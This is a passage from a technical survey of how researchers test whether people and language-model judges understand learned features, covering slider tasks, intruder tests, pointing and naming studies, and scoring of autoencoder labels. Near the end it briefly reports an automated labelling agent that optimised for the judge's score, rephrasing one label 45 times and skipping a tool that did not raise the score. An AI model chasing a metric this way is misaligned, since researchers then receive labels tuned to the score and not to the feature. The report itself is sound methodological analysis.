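For any v, the mismatch is lowest at u = 0.8v, and for any u, it is lowest at v = 0.8u. Each move therefore leaves the slider just moved 80% as far off as the other. If v starts one unit away, the person needs ten moves to bring a slider within 0.11 of its correct setting. Many people would give up before then, so the disentangled code would have a higher completion rate even if nobody understood either code.

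Ross and colleagues discuss a related objection, that some decoders produce a narrower range of outputs and so make it easier to reach the target by chance. On the digits, the plain autoencoder did have the widest range, judging by how accurately it could rebuild new images. But people did better with the digit-control model than with the model that had only the extra penalty, even though the digit-control model had a wider range. The ground-truth model for Sinelines can produce every curve in the dataset exactly, and it had the highest completion rate of all.

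That deals with the range of outputs, but not with sliders that interfere with one another. How people behaved is better evidence of understanding. Students who understood the sliders could often go through them just once, because they already knew which way to move each one. Crowd workers improved most consistently from earlier to later questions on the ground-truth and digit-control models, and sometimes got worse on the plain autoencoder. Five students also labeled a slider in similar ways, which wouldn't happen if they were adjusting it blindly.

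A later study, *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022), avoided the weakness of showing participants an agreement percentage. In it, 138 people used between one and ten sliders to reproduce computer-generated faces and decided for themselves when they had finished. With plain sliders, they tended to start at the top and try each one in turn, and their first moves often took them further from the target. Each extra slider raised the number of actions by about 19%. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders.

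Dang and colleagues also tested sliders with a strip of preview images. People made fewer and better-directed moves with the previews, but there was no evidence that they finished faster or more accurately. The researchers conclude that the previews mainly taught people how to use the sliders and may not have helped them explain what the sliders did. Of the 78 people who suggested improvements, 35% asked for labels.

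People can even find a target without adjusting any features themselves. In *Learning a face space for experiments on human identity* (2018), groups of ten people ranked portraits by how closely they matched a description such as "a young boy with red hair". A program then moved the code towards the higher-ranked portraits, and after several rounds it produced faces that fitted the description. Finding the target is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that someone understands the features. A stricter version of the slider task would ask people to predict what a slider will change before they move it.

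Ross and colleagues doubt that people can make sense of codes with a hundred entries unless only a few matter at a time, and image generators often use longer codes. *LatentGandr* (2026) handles codes of 512 or more entries by finding a few main directions of variation around the current point and letting the user control those. This makes exploration manageable, but the same slider may have different effects at different points.

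The distance measure also has to suit the data. Eight of the ten students said the percentage for digits did not match their own sense of similarity. For the bank's payments, a measure that counted matching fields would rate two payments as nearly identical if only the payee differed, even though the fraud feature depends mainly on the payee. The task also needs a decoder, so researchers usually test understanding of features in classifiers and language models with example images or words instead.

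### Adding a decoder to a classifier

*Explaining classifiers by constructing familiar concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022) describes ClaDec, a method that trains a decoder to rebuild each input image from the activations at one layer of a fixed, existing classifier. If a rebuilt handbag has the right shape but the wrong shade of grey, the layer has probably discarded the shade. The decoder may also cause such errors, so Schneider and Vlachos train an ordinary autoencoder with the same architecture for comparison. Only details that are lost in ClaDec's image but kept in the autoencoder's count as evidence about the classifier.

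The decoder can also learn from the classifier's answers. Its loss is

(1 − α) Σᵢ (Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ)² + α · L(C(X̂), Y)

where X is the original image, X̂ the rebuilt one, and L the classifier's error on the rebuilt image given the correct class Y. A higher α makes the image reflect the classifier more strongly and resemble the original less. At α = 1 people can no longer recognize the object.

To check faithfulness, Schneider and Vlachos trained new classifiers on the rebuilt images. In a test on the second-to-last layer of one network, with photographs of 100 kinds of object, accuracy was 60% on ClaDec's images and 53% on the reference images, even though the reference images were closer to the originals. The layer had apparently kept the information that mattered for classification. For the last layer, accuracy was lower on ClaDec's images (39%) than on the reference images (51%). In another test,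 the decoder rebuilt images more accurately from an untrained classifier with random weights than from a trained one, so a detail that appears in a rebuilt image may have passed through the layer without the classifier using it.

Schneider and Vlachos also showed pairs of original and rebuilt clothing images to 59 people, most of whom knew nothing about deep learning, and asked what the AI had kept or changed. The researchers judged 98% of the 295 written answers valid. However, they counted an answer as valid if it described a visible difference, which depends more on eyesight than on knowledge of the classifier. The instructions had already mentioned shape, texture and grey tone, and the participants did not see the reference images. The study had no comparison group and did not ask participants to predict how the classifier would treat a new image.

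Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, did include a comparison. Their system, LAPEX, trains a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images and displays the autoencoder's compressed representation of images as a map. Users can pick two points, move a slider between them, and watch the generated image and the classifier's prediction change. Because the map comes from the autoencoder, it shows how the classifier responds to generated images, not the classifier's internal features.

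Sixteen computer scientists used LAPEX and a static t-SNE plot in turn. When asked how an image must change for the classifier to give a different answer, they scored an average of 90% with LAPEX and 63% with the plot. The difference was statistically significant, though smaller than a study with 16 people can reliably detect. LAPEX's slider shows the changes that the question asks about, so its advantage is unsurprising. Scores for locating the boundary between two classes and for ranking pairs of classes by similarity did not differ significantly between the tools. People who used the static plot second were more confident about the boundary with the plot, whose clusters looked more distinct, than with LAPEX.

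Vanbrabant and colleagues then asked participants to rank three regions of the map by how much they would trust the classifier there. One region contained a single class, one contained overlapping classes, and one contained no real data. The region without data was blank in the static plot, but LAPEX filled it with generated images and confident predictions, and nine of the 16 participants then ranked it above a region with real examples. The researchers recommend marking generated images clearly and showing how far each one is from the nearest real example.

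## Testing understanding with examples: find the odd one out, point, and name

Tests that use examples need only a set of inputs and the feature's activation on each. An early version, from research on text, used words as the examples.

### Finding the intruder

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) studied whether people could understand topic models. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. Topics are learned features without names, and researchers usually interpret one by reading its most probable words.

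In the *word intrusion* test, a participant sees a topic's five most probable words mixed with a sixth, the intruder. The intruder is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so that people cannot spot it just because it is rare. One of Chang and colleagues' illustrations is

dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow

Most people pick "apple" because the other five words name animals. With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess. A topic's score, called *model precision*, is the share of participants who find the real intruder. Eight people answered each question, so a topic scores 0.875 if seven of them find it. Random guessing would score about 0.17.

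One topic from *New York Times* articles had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" among its top words. Seven of the eight participants chose "taxis" as the intruder, even though it belonged to the topic. At most one participant could have found the real intruder, so the topic's precision was no higher than 0.125.

Researchers had mostly compared topic models by how well they predicted the words in new documents. Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles and found that the kind that generally predicted best had the topics people understood least. They suggest the test may be partly responsible, because that model learns topics that are related to one another, and an intruder from a related topic is hard to spot.

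They also tested how the model represented individual documents. Participants read a document's title and first few sentences, then tried to pick out the one topic of four that the model had given little weight. Their choices matched the model's weights well for the article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, and poorly for the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) used word intrusion on embeddings of single words. They trained a sparse autoencoder to turn 300-number GloVe and word2vec embeddings into codes of 1,000 features. Participants saw a feature's top four words and one intruder, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Three people answered each question, and the majority's choice counted.

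The share of correct answers rose from 23% for the original GloVe dimensions to 68% for the sparse features, and from 26% to 75% for word2vec. An earlier sparse method reached 28% for GloVe and 42% for word2vec, so sparsity alone does not make features readable. The top words for one word2vec dimension included "asylum", "intercepted", "skater" and "flats", while those for a sparse feature included "theorem", "mathematical", "mathematician" and "equations".

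For the original GloVe dimensions, all three participants chose the same word in 22% of questions, compared with the 4% expected from random guessing. Yet the majority's choice was correct hardly more often than a random guess. Some words apparently stand out from almost any list, and people can share a wrong impression of a feature.

An intrusion score can also be high when people only partly understand a feature. Suppose an analyst at the bank sees payments 1, 2 and 3, which activate the feature most strongly, along with payment 8, which went to an old payee by day. The analyst easily picks payment 8 as the odd one out, but believes that the feature detects only night payments to new payees, when it is also active by day and on payments from new phones. Researchers now use intruder tests on language model features too, but a test built from the strongest examples mainly shows whether those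 examples have something recognisable in common.

### Choosing between two images

A stricter test asks people to predict the activation on inputs they have not seen. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test for units of InceptionV1, the photograph classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. A unit here is one of the network's pattern detectors, with its activation averaged over the whole image. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. Guessing would be right half the time.

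In the first experiment, ten people were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% without examples. A program makes the synthetic images by adjusting pixels step by step to raise the activation. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline, so they were surprised that the photographs helped more. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between specialists and lay participants.

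Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time. No newer model had units easier to understand than InceptionV1's, although several were much larger or were trained on far more images.

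Even 80% accuracy overstates how well people could predict the units' behaviour, because the two new images came from the extreme ends of the activation range, which made the choice as easy as possible. For two models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell almost to chance with synthetic images.

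Another variant tests whether people know which part of an image activates a unit. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a different part of each with a square. Participants chose the copy that would activate the unit more. They were right 60% of the time without examples and 66% to 68% with them, whether the examples were photographs or synthetic images. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better.

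People could score above 50% without knowing anything about the unit. They know from photographs in general that a square over blue sky usually matters less than one over a dog. A rule that always picked the copy whose covered part was less varied was right 63% of the time.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, accordingly defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

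P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

In the test with covered squares, this is only 0.06 to 0.08. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, it is about 0.4 for photographs.

### A flaw in the baseline

The subtraction works only if the comparison condition leaves out just the examples whose effect is being measured. Borowski and colleagues left out all the examples, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether people were using the strongly activating images or the weakly activating ones. Suppose the weakly activating images show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs. A participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit detects. Three participants said that the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions. The researchers themselves were often surprised that people had found the right answer.

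Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. The mid-range images carry little or no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on the strong examples should have scored 50%.

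For ResNet-50, an image classifier, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, a classifier with a different design, 46 participants were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials. Both results are significantly above chance. The earlier study of nine models had put ResNet-50 ahead by 83% to 80%, but subtracting the new baselines reverses the order. Colin and colleagues use 53% as the second baseline:

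| Model | Accuracy | Baseline | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60% | 23 |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53% | 27 |

The reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction. Suppose instead that people understand the unit well enough to answer correctly in a share k of trials, and do as well as the baseline b in the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (accuracy − b)/(1 − b)

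This gives nearly equal results: 23/40 (57.5%) for ResNet-50 and 27/47 (57.4%) for ViT-B/32. The control experiment shows that the original three-point lead is little evidence that people understand ViT-B/32 better.

Using the weakly activating images is also legitimate. The bank's analysts would learn something real from seeing that payments to old payees usually leave the feature inactive. But elimination helps more with some models than with others, and it lets people score well without being able to recognise the feature. It may also explain some of the gain Gu and colleagues found when they added low-activation images to their own two-image test.

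### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests that give participants no wrong answers to rule out. They used these tests on six *vision transformers*, models that divide an image into patches and compute a representation of each. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled photographs. The other four are general-purpose *foundation models*. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text.

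The features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on each model's final layer. Colin and colleagues used the same 559 photographs for every model, each from a different broad class. For each photograph, they selected the three features that contributed most to the model's classification, which gave 1,677 trials per model. Participants in both tests saw the same explanation of a feature: a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature was active.

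In the pointing test, which the researchers call *localizability*, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. A heatmap of that photograph, which participants do not see, determines the score. Let p be the share of its pixels with values no higher than the clicked pixel's, and p_μ the share with values no higher than the heatmap's average. The score is

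s = 0.5 − 0.5(p_μ − p)/p_μ if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5(p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise

Suppose a feature is active in a small part of the photograph, so 70% of the pixels are below the average and p_μ is 0.7. If a participant clicks on a pixel with a higher value than 94% of the others, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3, or 0.9. A click on a pixel at the 35th percentile would score 0.25, and a click on the pixel with the highest value would score 1.

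Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but it is the score for clicking on a pixel of average activation. If 70% of random clicks landed on pixels below that average, with a mean score of 0.25, and the other 30% had a mean score of 0.75, the overall mean would be 0.4. It would be 0.5 only if half the pixels were below average activation, so features that are active in a small area have a lower true baseline.

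A larger worry is that people may just click on the main object. General knowledge of photographs was enough to score 60% in the test with covered squares, and it could help here too. Colin and colleagues argue that participants must rely on real understanding because there is no wrong alternative to rule out. However, they did not repeat their control with uninformative examples for the pointing test, so nobody knows how much of the score comes from the explanation.

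In the naming test, which the researchers call *semanticity*, participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The test covered about 300 features per model. CLIP, which is also one of the six models under test, then scores the descriptions. It represents texts and images in the same space, so a text and an image with similar content should have representations that point in similar directions. If t is the representation of the description and i₁ to i₉ are those of small crops from the nine example photographs, centred on the spots where the feature is most active, then

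plausibility = (1/9) Σₖ cos(t, iₖ)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two representations. In practice the scores run from 0.13 to 0.35, and a description paired with images of a different feature scores 0.19 on average. A second measure, agreement, uses a language model to compare the descriptions that different people wrote for the same feature.

Altogether, 377 participants passed the quality checks and gave about 13,400 responses. The table shows each model's median scores on the tests and its participants' average confidence. The last column gives its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as reported by Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

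| Model | Pointing (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0 |

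ViT-B did better than all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on pointing and both naming measures. In pointing, the smaller ViT-S was barely ahead of CLIP and DINOv3. The researchers suggest that foundation models may develop features that work well but make little sense to people. Another possible reason is that the photographs and the choice of important features both came from ImageNet classification, which may favour models trained to predict labels.

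The results also depend on the autoencoders. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, it recovered only about half of the original features for CLIP and DINOv3. However, leaving out the unrecovered features changed each model's pointing score by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead.

### Is CLIP a fair judge of names?

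One objection is that CLIP was scoring descriptions of its own features. Colin and colleagues scored the same descriptions with six other models that compare text with images. These models' scores for individual descriptions correlated with CLIP's at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. ViT-B still ranked above the four foundation models and SigLIP still ranked last whichever model did the scoring, including SigLIP itself.

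CLIP ranked first among the foundation models when it was also the judge. When BLIP was the judge instead, CLIP scored 0.316, well below DINOv2 (0.372) and DINOv3 (0.370). The finding that supervised features are easier to name therefore looks reliable, but the ranking of the foundation models depends on the judge.

The crops are meant to reward people for describing the feature rather than the whole object. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 on the full images. On the crops, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.290 and "stingray" scored 0.261. Even so, the ranking of models hardly changed when Colin and colleagues used full images instead.

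The deeper difficulty is that any such judge compares a description only with pictures, not with the feature itself. "Flying bird" could fit the crops for Gu and colleagues' tail feature as well as "pale tail" does. The researchers therefore call the score plausibility, which doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The judge also sees only the strongest examples, so it cannot penalise a description that omits a weaker second meaning. Colin and colleagues accept that the score is a proxy, and point out that most of the models they tested have no way of relating words to their features. Edited image pairs like those of Klotz and colleagues would test a description more directly, because they could show whether adding the named property activates the feature.

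### Locality and performance

The clearest difference between the models with high and low scores was *locality*, meaning how far a feature's activity is confined to a small part of the image. If x is the list of a heatmap's n pixel values, the measure is

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four equally active pixels, the ratio is 4/2 and H is 0. If only one of the four is active, the ratio is 1 and H is 1.

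Across the six models, average locality correlated with pointing (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). This makes sense because a feature active on one spot gives people something definite to look at. Some of the correlation with pointing could come from the method, since heatmaps determine both locality and the score for a click. But agreement, which compares only the words people wrote, also correlates with locality.

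The comparison between DINOv2 and DINOv3 also fits. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored almost nine points higher in pointing, though the two models differ in other ways. But Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people understood it when they compared individual units in their nine models. They used the forced-choice test and studied ordinary units, many of which may have several meanings. Locality may matter less in that test because participants don't have to say where the unit is active.

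Colin and colleagues also conclude that a model's performance does not predict how understandable its features are. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of −0.48 with pointing, which was not significant. Performance at dividing an image into labelled regions had correlations of −0.54 with pointing and −0.77 with plausibility, neither significant. Performance at recognising which patches belong to the same object had correlations close to zero.

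With only six models, though, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to reach the usual threshold for significance, so the study would probably miss even a substantial trade-off. The rank correlation between accuracy and pointing in the table is about −0.75. The study gives no good evidence that better models have less understandable features, but it cannot rule this out.

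The small number of models also makes some of the positive results less certain. Colin and colleagues checked whether the models grouped pictures as people do, using data in which people picked the odd one out of three. Agreement on broad categories, such as a buffalo being more like a spider than like grass, correlated with pointing at 0.84 on one dataset (p = 0.036) and 0.71 on another (p = 0.11). Agreement on fine visual detail showed no significant relationship with pointing. Since the researchers tried about ten properties, one correlation of 0.84 could easily have arisen by chance. The relationship between locality and plausibility (p < 0.001) is much less likely to have done so.

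### Feeling sure of the wrong thing

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average confidence of 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 came last in pointing and in agreement between descriptions, and second to last in plausibility. This may explain why other researchers have treated its features as a reference for interpretable representations. The example images feel as if they make sense to people looking through them, and without a test people can't tell that this feeling is unreliable.

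The highest and lowest average confidence ratings differ by only 0.3 points. People gave these ratings in the naming test, so they measure confidence in the descriptions, not in the clicks. Still, people were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, which were the least consistent of any model's. Overall, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

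Confidence sometimes matches accuracy. In the forced-choice test, Borowski and colleagues found that people were both more confident and more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images.

The gap may exist because people rate how well a description fits the examples they see, which give little information about the inputs they don't see. An analyst who had seen only the three bank payments that activated the feature most strongly would have no reason to ask about the customer's phone.

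## Scoring written labels, with people and with language models as judges

A written label can be plausible without being faithful, so researchers score labels by how well a reader can use them to predict a feature's activations on new text. The reader is usually a language model, called the *judge*, because an autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check.

### What each score measures

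The oldest scoring method is *simulation*, which Bills and colleagues used for their labels of GPT-2's neurons. The judge reads a label and predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Simulation takes a lot of computation, so most researchers now ask the judge simpler questions. In *detection*, the judge decides whether a passage contains any token that activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the feature.

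Detection and fuzzing don't test whether a label predicts how strongly a feature activates. In the example of the bank's eight payments, a judge that reads the label "payments to new payees" and predicts the same activation for all four such payments gets a correlation of 0.88. With the label "payments to new payees, especially at night", it might predict 7 for the three night payments, 3 for the daytime one and 0 for the rest, which would raise the correlation to 0.98. The detection score would stay the same, because both labels fit the same four payments.

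A detection score also depends on which inactive passages, or *negatives*, the judge sees. Most researchers choose them at random, which usually makes them easy to rule out. Ma and colleagues found that replacing random negatives with near misses exposed biases in existing labelling methods.

Other scores start from the label and work back to the feature. A language model writes new texts that fit the label, and the researcher counts how many activate the feature. This is a test of *sensitivity*, meaning how reliably the feature responds to text of the right kind. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, combine it with a test of the label's limits:

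coverage = share of texts written to fit the label that activate the feature

rejection = share of texts written to fall just outside the label that leave the feature inactive

The score combines its two parts the way F₁ combines precision and recall, so it is low if either part is low. Liu and colleagues pass a label only if both parts are at least 0.8.

### One feature, two labels

Suppose the bank's analysts are choosing between "unusual payments" and "night payments to new payees". They give a judge ten payments that activate the feature and ten random ones that don't. With "unusual payments", the judge marks all ten active payments and one inactive one. The label looks excellent, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 10/11, or 0.91. With "night payments to new payees", the judge marks only three of the active payments and none of the inactive ones, for a precision of 1 and a recall of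 0.3.

The analysts then replace the random payments with ten near misses, which are large night payments that customers made to old payees from their usual phones. These are unusual, and the judge marks eight of them, so the first label's precision falls to 10/18, or 0.56, while the second label's precision stays at 1.

Finally, a language model writes ten payments that fit each label and ten that fall just outside it. Only four of the ten "unusual" payments involve a new payee or a new phone, so that label's coverage is 0.4. All ten night payments to new payees activate the feature, but so do five daytime payments to new payees, which fall just outside that label.

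| Test | "Unusual payments" | "Night payments to new payees" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Precision with random negatives | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Precision with near misses | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Coverage | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Rejection | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Near misses chosen because they resemble texts that activate the feature reveal when a label is too broad, while Liu and colleagues' near misses, written to fall just outside what the label describes, reveal when it is too narrow.

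Even the precision of 0.91 depends on half of the test payments activating the feature. Suppose only 1% of payments activate it in practice, and the judge wrongly marks 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 payments, the judge would then mark 10 correctly and 99 wrongly. That is a precision of 0.09, so a label that scores well on a balanced test may predict poorly on ordinary payments.

### Scoring a feature without a label

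When a label scores badly, the label may be wrong or the feature may have no clear meaning. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) try to separate these two cases by leaving the label out. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell active examples from inactive ones, even if nobody can put the difference into words.

Paulo and Belrose's first test adapts word intrusion. The participant sees five passages of 32 tokens, four of which activate the feature, and picks out the intruder, the one that doesn't. The active tokens are highlighted, and the intruder has a similar number of random tokens highlighted so that it doesn't stand out. To avoid testing only the strongest examples, they sort activations by strength into ten bands and draw all four active passages from one band.

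The researchers took the test themselves, on 105 features from a small language model. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Participants without their experience might do worse.

In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different band of activation strength. The language model Llama 3.1 70B picked out that passage 51% of the time when it came from the weakest band and the other four came from the strongest, but only about 13% of the time when the bands were reversed. If features indicated only whether a property was present, the bands would look alike and accuracy would stay near 20%. Passages that activate a feature strongly apparently have something in common that weakly activating ones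 often lack.

The second test, *example embedding*, doesn't need a large language model. A small model turns each passage into an embedding. For a new active passage q, the test computes

Δ = (average cosine between q and the active examples) − (average cosine between q and the inactive examples)

and does the same for an inactive passage, with the two groups swapped. If the feature has a consistent meaning, passages should be closer to their own group. Paulo and Belrose had to train the embedding model further for this, because standard models did not seem to understand the highlighting.

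They then compared four automatic scores with human accuracy on the intruder test:

| Automatic score | Uses a label? | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder test, done by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |

Fuzzing agrees with people about as well as the scores that use no label, so leaving out the label makes testing simpler but not clearly more accurate. The low figure for detection is more worrying because researchers use detection widely. None of the correlations could be perfect, because people answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature. Someone who would be right 64% of the time in the long run could easily score 50% or 75% on so few questions.

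A label-free score also can't show whether a particular label is right. A feature may have an obvious meaning but a wrong label, and the label is what most readers see.

### How closely model judges match people

Model judges can stand in for people if the same features and labels are easy or hard for both. In the intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human scores. On a set of 40 features that two people both judged, their scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached only 0.52 in a similar comparison, so the choice of judge matters. People mostly scored higher than Claude, which suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns that people cannot see.

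*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three human annotators to check its model judge, GPT-5-mini. For each of 30 features, each annotator read examples where the feature was active, wrote a label, and predicted whether the feature would be active in 15 new passages. The annotators' predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average. But the correlation between the human and model scores for the features averaged only 0.74, and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86.

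Both can be true because most passages are inactive and easy. Suppose that three of the 15 passages activate each feature, which makes 90 active passages and 360 inactive ones. A judge that answered "inactive" every time would already match a perfect judge on 80% of them. Now suppose that:

- A person and a model both recognise all 360 inactive passages.
- For three features, both have useless labels and miss all the active passages.
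- For six other features, only the person misses a passage, and for another six, only the model does.

The two sets of predictions differ on 12 of 450, so they match on 97.3%. A feature's score is the share of its 15 predictions that are correct. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.76, but nearly all of that correlation comes from the three useless labels. Without them, the correlation would be −0.29 and the match rate would still be 97%.

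The easy passages raise the match rate but don't help distinguish between labels. If most labels score 14 or 15 out of 15, a single disagreement changes their order. Jin and colleagues use the judge to compare averages over many features, and it is probably good enough for that. Their figures give less support for using it to choose the better of two good labels for one feature, which is harder. The annotators also wrote their own labels, so some of the disagreement may come from the labels rather than the judging.

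Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, ran a test closer to a reviewer's work, in which people used labels that a language model had written. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings that a search system compares to match medical questions with relevant documents. Five medical experts each read 30 pairs of a label and a passage, and rated whether the labeled feature would be active on the passage, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes).

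The experts' average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth and an AUROC of 0.92. The *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The 15 active and 15 inactive passages make 225 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.92 means the experts ranked about 207 pairs correctly. They classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly and mistook three active passages for inactive ones.

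This is good evidence that experts can use some labels, but it does not show how good a typical label is. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automatic scores. They counted a passage as active only if the feature was among its 20 strongest, which leaves out the weak activations that are hardest to predict. Averaging five people's ratings also removes mistakes that a single reviewer would make. With 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy is about 74% to 97%.

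The model judge's average correlation on the same collection of documents was only 0.44. This score isn't directly comparable with the experts' because the judge worked alone and on features that nobody had selected for high scores. Bouchacourt and Brison also used this judge to compare several kinds of explanation. It did about equally well with a label from a language model (0.440) and a list of characteristic words (0.439), and worse with example passages (0.308). At least for this small model, summaries were more useful than examples.

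### Expert labels that scored worse

In their report on the labelling program Delphi, Parkhamchuk and Payne also tested labels written by interpretability researchers. These experts could try their own prompts and change a feature's activation to see what happened. An automated agent with similar tools generated a second set of labels, and Delphi generated a third from examples alone. The three sets covered the same 27 features.

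The report's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. These figures are not comparable, since the first is a detection score and the other two are averages of three scores. The like-for-like results are:

| Labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
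| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The embedding score, which compares labels and passages using their embeddings, is nearly the same for all three. The experts' labels score poorly only when a language model has to apply them.

One feature responds to "so far". Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which also mentioned "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59%. Every passage with "so far" fits both labels, and random passages rarely contain "to date", so the extra phrases should have made little difference to a competent reader. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, probably had trouble applying the longer label. Another expert label scored 30.5%, below chance, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests.

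The expert described a third feature as anticipating a next word related to applications. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better described by their effect on what the model writes next. Detection scores don't measure how well a label describes that effect, because the judge has to predict when the feature is active.

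Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels are better and that the judge penalises careful qualifications. The experts had looked at weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier than the strongest examples. But Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria for "better" themselves, and nobody tested which of the competing labels helped other people predict more accurately. A label that confuses a language model might also confuse a busy reviewer. The results do show that the score depends on both the label and the judge, and that a label can score lower because it is harder to apply.

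The score also influenced the agent's behaviour. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. It rarely used its tool for studying a feature's effect on output, as doing so did not raise the score. In one case it rephrased a label 45 times for a 2% improvement it was trying to reach. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

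Some features are also harder to label than others. The best label averaged 91.6% for features where one token accounted for at least half of the total activation, but 76.7% for features where no token accounted for more than a tenth.

### The same feature in other texts

A label can be accurate for one collection of text and wrong for another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested neuron 221, which had seemed to respond to song titles, on more datasets. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described historical events or began with dates. In novels, they described people handling documents, cards and other objects.

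To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. Across four datasets, a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. But the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of neurons. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore no evidence that the model uses that neuron or direction for anything in particular.

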